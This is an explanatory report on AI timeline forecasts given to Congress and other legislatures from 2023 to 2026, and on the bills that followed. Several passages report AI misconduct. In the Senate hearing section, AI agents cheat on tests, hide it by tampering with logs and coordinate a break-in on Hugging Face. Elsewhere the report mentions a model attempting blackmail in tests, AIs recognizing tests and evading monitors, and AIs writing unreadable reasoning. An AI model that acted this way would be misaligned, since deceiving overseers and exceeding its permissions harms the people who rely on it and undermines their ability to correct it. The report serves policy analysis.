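Bengio told the senators that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be anywhere from a few years to a few decades away. He was especially worried that it might arrive within five years, because safeguards might take longer to develop. He gave no probabilities, so the senators could not tell which end of the range he thought more likely. The range included both Kokotajlo's present forecast and the AI Impacts survey's estimate of 2042.

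Russell focused on how people could keep power forever over machines that would eventually become more powerful than people themselves. His argument doesn't depend on when such machines arrive, but an earlier arrival would leave researchers less time to find an answer.

### The closed forums

In the fall of 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums. These were private discussions rather than hearings, so the public record consists mainly of the participants' written statements. The eighth forum, on December 6, was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

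Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. He told the senators that they could not reuse the approach of the past fifty years. Governments have often made technologies safer by studying accidents and changing the rules. If Bourgon is right, that method fails for general AI because people may not be able to correct the mistake after the first serious accident.

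Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said at the same forum that he found the extinction scenarios implausible. He argued that people already have long experience of controlling things more powerful than any individual, such as corporations and states.

The two men disagree about whether that experience applies to AI. Corporations and states consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press, and who want humanity to survive for their own reasons. A company made up of AIs might have none of these checks. But Ng's argument is stronger if AI remains divided among many systems and owners that can restrain one another.

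### What company insiders said

The Judiciary subcommittee held another hearing on the subject on September 17, 2024, with four witnesses who had inside experience of AI companies: Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

Toner (2024), a former member of OpenAI's board, described in her written statement a gap between how people inside the leading AI companies talk about AI and how the public discusses it. She told the senators that people at the companies treated AGI as a serious goal, and that many thought achieving it would be extremely disruptive and might even cause human extinction. Her testimony is good evidence of what AI developers believe but weaker evidence that they are right, since she was mainly reporting other people's opinions.

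Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, said it was plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most but not all valuable work. OpenAI had announced a model called o1 days earlier. Saunders was struck that o1 could win gold at an international programming contest for which its predecessor would have failed to qualify.

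OpenAI itself reported a more modest result. The system ranked near the middle of the human contestants under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and reached the gold-medal standard only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000. This was still rapid progress, but a system that needs thousands of attempts depends on someone else to identify the one that works. Saunders acknowledged that significant gaps remained. His "as little as three years" was also the early end of his range, not his median, so his testimony is consistent with thinking AGI more likely in the 2030s.

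Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, and Harris, who had worked at Meta, spoke more about how companies already behave. Mitchell wanted developers to study a system's likely effects before building it, and to document their data and tests. Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation does not work but that Congress still had time to act. Blumenthal took this as an assurance that it was not too late.

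### Two company leaders in 2025

Altman returned to Congress on May 8, 2025, to testify to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). He said AI would be at least as important as the internet. According to a comparison that thezvi quotes, he had proposed a licensing agency two years earlier but now thought it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

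His advice had changed even though he still expected AGI soon. That same year he said publicly that it would probably arrive before January 2029, so a legislator could not have inferred his forecast from how much regulation he wanted.

On June 25, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the House select committee on competition with China a much earlier date. He expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months, and said that Anthropic expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. This matched the company's published prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Clark did not say what a system would have to do to meet these descriptions, so supporters could cite AI's results in mathematics as evidence that he was right, while critics could cite its small effect on most people's jobs as evidence that he was wrong.

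He also discussed tests in which an Anthropic model had attempted blackmail. He argued that people would not want a system that did this even occasionally to design its own successor. Kokotajlo made the same argument to senators in more detail 15 months later.

### Warnings and reassurance in early 2026

Bengio gave no year when he addressed Canada's House of Commons in March 2026. International Business Times quotes him as saying that it was unacceptable to deploy dangerous models that people could use against Canadians or that could evade human control, and that "that is on the horizon", which could mean months or years.

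In written testimony to a House cybersecurity subcommittee on June 4, Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that the newest models' performance did not reflect "a sudden jump in model capability". As evidence, he cited a forecast from early 2025, in which four researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. He reported that they were largely right.

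The example is good evidence that forecasters can extend a trend by a year, but weaker evidence about the abilities the scores represent. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and that many of the problems it audited had tests that rejected correct answers.

Steady progress is also compatible with early dates, because a task length that doubles every few months can soon reach a full working year. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the four researchers behind the successful forecast, told senators in September that AI companies might fully automate AI research within two years.

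### What Hinton meant by a year

On September 16, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers at the hour-long session as Hinton, Cotra and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) notes that nobody took an oath or kept a public record, so outsiders know only what those present chose to repeat.

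The best-known remark is Hinton's "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," which NDTV Profit (2026), citing NBC News, reports as his answer when asked how long lawmakers had to act. He was therefore describing the time left to put safeguards in place, which runs until around September 2027. He did not say that superintelligence would arrive by then.

He discussed superintelligence separately. He said predictions had once put it 30 or 50 years away, then 10 or 20, and that many researchers were now saying "only a few years". He was summarizing other people's forecasts and did not give a year of his own.

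The two remarks are consistent because safeguards take time to set up. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and an agency would need two years after a law passed to hire staff, write rules and start inspecting companies. Congress would then have one year to pass the law. If the agency needed only six months, Congress would have two and a half years. Someone could therefore accept Hinton's date for superintelligence and still disagree with his deadline.

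The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported the remark both correctly and incorrectly in one article, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. An early paragraph correctly describes a year in which to introduce safeguards before people lose control. The next paragraph attaches the same words to the end of Hinton's comment on superintelligence, which changes "only a few years" to "maybe a year". A reader who saw only the second version would think Hinton had forecast superintelligence by the fall of 2027.

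Reports also differ on where Hinton gave this warning. NDTV Profit places it inside the briefing, while Fourlis says he gave it to reporters as he left. A remark to reporters would not be evidence of what members heard in private. Hinton explained the warning to reporters afterwards, saying that AI was now designing better AI and that this would get out of control unless people slowed down.

### The Senate hearing of September 30, 2026

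Two weeks later, five witnesses testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) names them as Painter, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. The committee's hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), links to the written statements.

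The occasion was an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The attackers were AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills. Painter described what METR had learned about them. Liu reports that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

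Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that larger effort. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, he also told the senators that agents could complete tasks that take human experts days. Agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use other AIs to monitor them.

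Painter's testimony was mostly about events that had already happened. In his written statement, he stressed that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed. The incident is strong evidence that current agents can work together towards goals nobody gave them. It doesn't establish when AI will automate research, or whether more capable agents would behave the same way.

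Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028, and he expected the danger to come from what companies would do next. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand members, and he said a company with automated research would have groups hundreds of times larger. Its human employees, he said, would resemble a board of directors overseeing a workforce made up entirely of AIs.

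These directors would depend on AIs to explain what the workforce was doing. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to examine the models' explanations closely. If people already struggle to examine the explanations of AIs they manage directly, they will find it harder when the AIs are training their own successors.

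Kokotajlo then explained why he expects it to become harder to notice misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. AIs increasingly recognize when people are testing them, so good behavior in a test may be weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of an AI's reasoning by reading the notes it writes before it answers, but he thinks this is coming to an end. AIs are also becoming better at hacking than people, which could let them alter the records investigators rely on.

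The July incident supports part of this. Kokotajlo said that the agents had gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, so the tests had failed to predict their behavior. But people discovered the attack, and METR reconstructed much of what the agents had done. The agents had tried to hide their actions, but their hacking skills were not yet good enough.

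Discovered incidents are a biased sample because an AI that successfully hid its actions would not appear among them, so their number doesn't measure how often concealment works. Companies could learn more by secretly arranging for an AI to misbehave and checking whether their monitors notice. This would measure how well the monitors catch known tricks, but not tricks that only a more capable AI would think of.

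Kokotajlo also claimed that tests would "soon provide almost no evidence" about how AIs behave in new situations. His examples don't justify a claim that strong. A test can still expose misbehavior by an AI that doesn't recognize it as a test, and developers can make tests look more like ordinary work. His claim that a good score should reassure people less as AIs get better at recognizing tests is better supported.

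According to the Turkish news report *ABD Senatosunda uzmanlar, süper zeka yarışının tehlikelerine karşı uyardı*, he added that a race to superintelligence could concentrate power in a few hands, raise the risk of world war, make bioterrorism easier and cause severe economic problems. These dangers could arise without misaligned AI. For example, a government or company could concentrate power or raise the risk of war with systems that followed their instructions exactly.

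Kokotajlo asked Congress for more transparency and for a limit on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for it. Reducing that share to 10% would cut it by four-fifths. The forecasts that the AI Futures Project published that August assumed no deliberate slowdown, but he did not mention this condition in his spoken statement. If his 50% forecast rests on the same assumption, his estimate without it should be lower, because Congress or the companies might do what he recommended.

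Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, in which an AI knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. He told the senators that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. This is close to Kokotajlo's date, but "could" might mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. The two forecasts may therefore differ more than they seem to.

Hobbhahn (2026) presents several measurements of AI's progress in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to speed up the code for training a small AI model, it made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

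The coding result is impressive, but it does not mean that research became 17 times faster, because running this code is only part of a research project. The 26% figure is closer to what Hobbhahn was forecasting, but it refers to work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. A company could also reach 80% quickly and then struggle with the rest if that part requires the most judgment.

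Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that it had already begun. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. This example involves only one model, and the researchers may have understood some of its reasoning, but it is direct evidence for Kokotajlo's warning about unreadable reasoning. Hobbhahn said that researchers had no reliable technical solution.

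Ohm spoke about who should pay when an agent causes harm, and gave no forecast. Lawmakers wrote many hacking laws with people in mind, and those laws require prosecutors to prove intent. He suggested strict liability for developers if agents killed or injured someone or damaged critical infrastructure, which would make a developer responsible even if it had not been careless. A court could apply this rule to the July attack or to a much more capable AI in 2035.

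Gaudette was the most reassuring of the five about what attackers could do with AI at the time. He said AI made attacks on industrial control systems faster and reduced the skill they required, but did not necessarily create new kinds of attack. He described an attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI directed the attacker to the utility's operating network and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords.

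An ordinary precaution stopped this attack, which counts against assuming that AI already gives every attacker extraordinary powers. But one case can't show that the same precautions would stop superintelligence. Gaudette also warned that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, so even familiar attacks could succeed more often.

### The New York hearing

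On October 5, Kokotajlo testified again, to the New York City Council, alongside Coxon and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Coxon had given no probability when he resigned from Anthropic, but at the hearing he said that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) includes the full sentence.

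Coxon therefore put the chance of losing control above 50%, without giving a deadline or a figure for extinction. His estimate is far above the AI Impacts survey's median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Part of the difference may come from the words "on the current path", which exclude futures in which governments or companies change course. People might also lose control and later regain it, which would not count as permanent disempowerment.

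His main reason was that developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand what drives the result. He also expected the pace to increase. OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* reports that he described automated AI researchers as a milestone for about 2027 or 2028, "not decades or even 5 years" away. Kokotajlo spoke of AI doing the whole research process autonomously within one to three years. That range, October 2027 to October 2029, is consistent with the median he had given the senators five days earlier.

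Council Speaker Julie Menin asked how the city should weigh safety against competition with China. Turner answered that there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building their own adversary, a misaligned AI that might one day be more powerful than China. He gave no date, and one listener could take the phrase to mean 20% while another took it to mean 70%.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent witnesses, who testified under oath about the dangers of AI and the companies' safety measures. Menin concluded from their answers that none of the four could quantify the risk of a cataclysm. The lack of a figure does not mean the witnesses thought the risk was small. Weeks earlier, Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but unlike Anthropic's witness, he was speaking for himself rather than the company.

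The table brings together the main forecasts and the testimony against early dates or extinction.

| Witness and occasion | Event | Date or probability given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, Senate, May 2023 | AGI | Perhaps fifty years away | Existing AI was unreliable |
| Amodei, Senate, July 2023 | AI that can fill in all the missing steps for a biological weapon | Substantial risk within two to three years | Tests with biosecurity specialists, extended into the future |
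| Bengio, Senate, July 2023 | Human-level AI | A few years to a few decades | His revised judgment after recent progress |
| Bourgon, Senate forum, December 2023 | Loss of control to very capable general AI | Expected; no date | General AI differs from earlier technologies |
| Ng, Senate forum, December 2023 | Human extinction from AI | Implausible | People already control powerful institutions |
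| Saunders, Senate, September 2024 | AGI, by OpenAI's definition | Plausible in as little as three years | Rapid gains, especially in programming |
| Clark, House, June 2025 | "Truly transformative" AI | By the end of 2026 | Anthropic's own expectations |
| Bengio, Canada's House of Commons, March 2026 | Dangerous models that could evade human control | "On the horizon" | His judgment of where AI was heading |
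| Meserole, House, June 2026 | No future event; recent progress in AI | No sudden jump | Scores matched an earlier forecast |
| Hinton, closed briefing, September 2026 | End of the time left for lawmakers to act | About a year | AI is helping to design better AI |
| Kokotajlo, Senate, September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 | AI already writes most code, and companies are training it to do research |
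| Hobbhahn, Senate, September 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers | Possible within two years | Gains in coding and in AI's share of research |
| Gaudette, Senate, September 2026 | No future event; present attacks on industrial systems | AI makes them faster and easier, not necessarily new | Cases such as the Monterrey attack |
| Coxon, New York City Council, October 2026 | Automated AI researchers | About 2027 or 2028 | Accelerating progress |
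| Coxon, New York City Council, October 2026 | Loss of human control | More than 50% on the current path; no date | Developers do not understand or fully control the systems they train |
| Turner, New York City Council, October 2026 | Misaligned AI that becomes an adversary | "Reasonably high chance"; no date | Companies are racing to build more powerful systems |

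## How have legislators responded?

Members of Congress have responded to these warnings with questions, statements and a growing number of bills. None of the bills that would restrict advanced AI had become law by December 4, 2026, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Statements are weaker evidence than votes of what members are prepared to do, because a member risks very little by talking about extinction but can lose a seat over a vote.

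### Questions in hearings

The senators who heard Altman testify in May 2023 asked about catastrophe, but only briefly. Blumenthal raised Altman's old warning about humanity's survival but turned it into an easier question about the effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare. Altman might not have mentioned his larger fear if Marcus had not pressed the point.

Two other senators came closer. Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, deliberately or by accident, and to name the rules they would adopt in response. Altman proposed an agency to license powerful models. In his question, Kennedy treated extinction as a serious possibility, but he focused on reckless people rather than AI that escapes control,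 and he did not ask about timing.

Members of Congress were proposing bills on more immediate problems at the time. Axios' *AI bill roundup* (2023), published on the day of the hearing, lists proposals to label AI-generated political advertisements and to train federal managers in AI. The bill closest to addressing existential risk sought to stop the government from letting an automated system launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress could pass that bill without taking a view on when AGI will arrive.

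Altman had also met at least 100 lawmakers outside hearings by July 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023). Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told the newspaper that warnings about the end of humanity could distract lawmakers from harms that were already happening. She advised lawmakers to ask what each company's proposals would do for its profits.

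Opening the September 2024 hearing with Toner and Saunders, Blumenthal said that AI as capable as people was no longer science fiction and mentioned predictions that it would arrive in one to three years. At Clark's hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. That committee's whole purpose was competition with China, so members could take the same forecast as a reason to slow AI development or to speed it up.

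Hawley still said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat when he chaired the hearing of September 30, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted to discuss how to hold companies responsible for their products instead of "all of this talk about the end of the world". Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, acknowledged the concerns but emphasized AI's potential uses.

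Hawley's approach doesn't require him to settle the forecasting dispute. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital, a court can decide who should pay whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty. But because companies pay only after the damage, liability would do little about a disaster that left no working courts. Hawley predicted that liability would make companies take more care beforehand, and that might still happen if smaller accidents had already cost them money.

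### The alarm of September 2026

Legislators' public statements changed much faster than the questions had. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

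Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted a guaranteed way to switch advanced AI off. He told CNN that if people couldn't turn off rogue systems, they might as well go to a South Pacific island "and wait for the apocalypse", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, was calmer. Solender quotes him as writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

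The party leaders in the House disagreed about whether Congress should act. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately", but that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. However, a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

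Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced AI, China's access to chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Two of those subjects would have been on the agenda without any forecasts of AGI.

The statements grew stronger after the November elections. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded to Alexandr Wang's post about superintelligence by saying that action "can't wait until 2027". In the first week of December, Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts said people could not control. He also said that Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency.

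### Reasons for going slowly

Johnson opposed acting quickly because he thought the industry's warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and a rushed law would let China take the lead. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He ruled out a moratorium but said the companies were free to slow down on their own.

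President Trump went further and called the issue a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took his comments as an indication that he would not sign a bill setting new rules. On September 29 he signed an accord with six technology executives under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP describes it as voluntary and notes that it left open the possibility of later regulation.

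In an interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the people giving the warnings: "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied that they should slow down. He also said the United States could not lose its lead to China, though the government planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents.

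Bessent's complaint is fair to people who only gave warnings, but several of the best-known people warning about AI also proposed solutions. Kokotajlo asked senators to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and Amodei called in his essay for placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Bessent may think these are bad solutions, but that is a different objection from saying that people offered none.

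A company that voluntarily slows down may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Companies could agree to slow down together, but they would risk breaking antitrust law. Some executives supported measures that Hawley said would exempt them from that law. He answered "no, no, no", because he didn't trust them to collude in the public interest. If Congress passes neither a rule nor an exemption, a company that believes its own warnings has to act alone or persuade the president to arrange something.

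The argument about China is strongest against a long American pause with no Chinese equivalent. It is much weaker against requiring companies to test models or keep a way to switch them off, because neither requirement has to delay a company for long. Senator John Thune, the Republican majority leader, seemed to recognize this difference. He told reporters, according to Reuters, that Congress could guard against the gravest dangers and still keep the country's lead in AI.

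Thune was still unsure that his bill would advance, and his deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote on any solution in the short time available. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's resignation. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax". He wanted the industry to write the first rules, and said Congress could then put some of them into law.

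Other members and officials put present harms first. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children from AI, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use the technology. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that Democrats might be wise to fit their bills to this list. Doing so might improve a bill's chances of becoming law, but nothing on the list deals directly with loss of control.

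### The bills

#### Keeping an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

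According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would give companies 15 days to report a serious incident. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

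The revenue test leaves a large gap, because the bill would not cover a very capable model that a company used privately to automate AI research and never sold. This is close to the situation Kokotajlo described to the Senate. A newly released model might also be exempt at first, because it would have earned nothing the year before, unless the department counted it as a new version of an older product.

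Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has a similar aim but leaves the companies in control of the switch. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports the exchange. Cost thresholds like Lieu's would exempt a hospital that built its own small system. They wouldn't fully address Paul's concern, because many products run on a few large models, and shutting down one of those models would shut down every product that relied on it.

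#### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23 and 24. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt the development of other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the halt would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure, so the halt would cover far more than the newest models.

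The halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. That could take a year or many years, and a president who opposed the law could prolong the halt, perhaps unintentionally, by failing to staff the department. During the halt, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a model to make it safer, unless the bill provides an exception. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

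Descriptions of what the bill would ban differ considerably. The sponsors' early summary covered AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Standard describes AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more specific criteria, including the AI's ability to speed up AI research, break into secured computer systems and keep operating when someone tries to shut it down.

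The choice affects when the ban would apply. AI that matches people is closer to what most forecasters call AGI, which the median expert on the LEAP panel expects around 2050 if it comes this century. But AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so if any one of the specific abilities were enough, the ban could apply to systems that exist today. If the ban required all of them, it might not apply for years.

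#### Testing and auditing

Blumenthal and Hawley have worked on AI together since the 2023 hearings. That September they published an outline of a framework under which an independent body would license companies that build the most powerful models, and people could sue those companies for harm. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. Hawley said a year later that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

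The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring note that this power extends to a company's internal use of a model, so it could cover the private research system that the AI Kill Switch Act does not. The bill had five cosponsors in July and 11 by mid-November.

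The bill's main obstacle is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The version introduced in July would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in some areas. That appeals to companies that don't want to follow 50 sets of rules, but it has put off some safety advocates and Democrats. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte, the Republican whose support made the bill bipartisan, had not agreed to the changes, so Trahan might gain Democrats but lose him.

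Thune, Ted Cruz of Texas and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. Reuters reports that, under the bill, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean, and the senators had not released any text. The table shows the latest reported status of each main proposal.

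| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Keep the ability to slow or shut down the most powerful systems | In the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Build in a kill switch that the company controls | Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on September 16 |
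| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Never build superintelligence; halt other advanced AI until safety rules exist | In committee in both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Undergo audits and report incidents | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| Energy Department testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal program to test advanced AI | Sponsors were seeking a vote in September |
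| "Duty of care" bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Show that precautions are reasonable | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Write federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced September 9 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Pay for harm from hacking by AI agents | Still a proposal in mid-November |

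PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that three Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner of Virginia, had introduced a bill on AI risk management and security. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, was preparing another bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards were in place.

### Votes and laws

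Congress has often moved more slowly than it promised. In 2023 Schumer said legislation would take "months", not years. Fox News' *The rise of AI* reported that this promise was still unmet as lawmakers prepared for the 2024 election. A bipartisan House task force published its report later that year. WYSO says party leaders showed little interest in this and similar efforts.

The AI measures that came to a vote mostly addressed issues other than human-level AI. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators could vote for removal because they feared superintelligence, but also because they wanted to protect children or believed in states' rights. The closest thing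 to a law about AGI is a provision in the defense act passed that December, which requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, but places no limits on developers.

In September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that allows passage without debate if no senator objects. Paul objected, which blocked the bill without a vote, so nobody knows how many senators supported it. Kennedy turned down Paul's alternative, a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, because he thought another study would cause more delay. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably afterwards too.

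So far he has been right, as the lame-duck session, in which departing members can still vote after the elections, had produced no law on advanced AI by December 4. On November 9, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with how data centers affect what people pay for electricity. Both parties' House leaders supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense bill, but the effort's momentum came from a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lieu said in November that Congress could still pass his kill switch bill before the session ended on January 3.

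The elections changed the prospects for 2027 more than the lame-duck session did. Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. House Democrats then elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Moran became one of three chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members.

These majorities are too small to overcome a filibuster or a veto. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all agreed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would then need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump remains president until January 2029, just after the date by which Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be automated.

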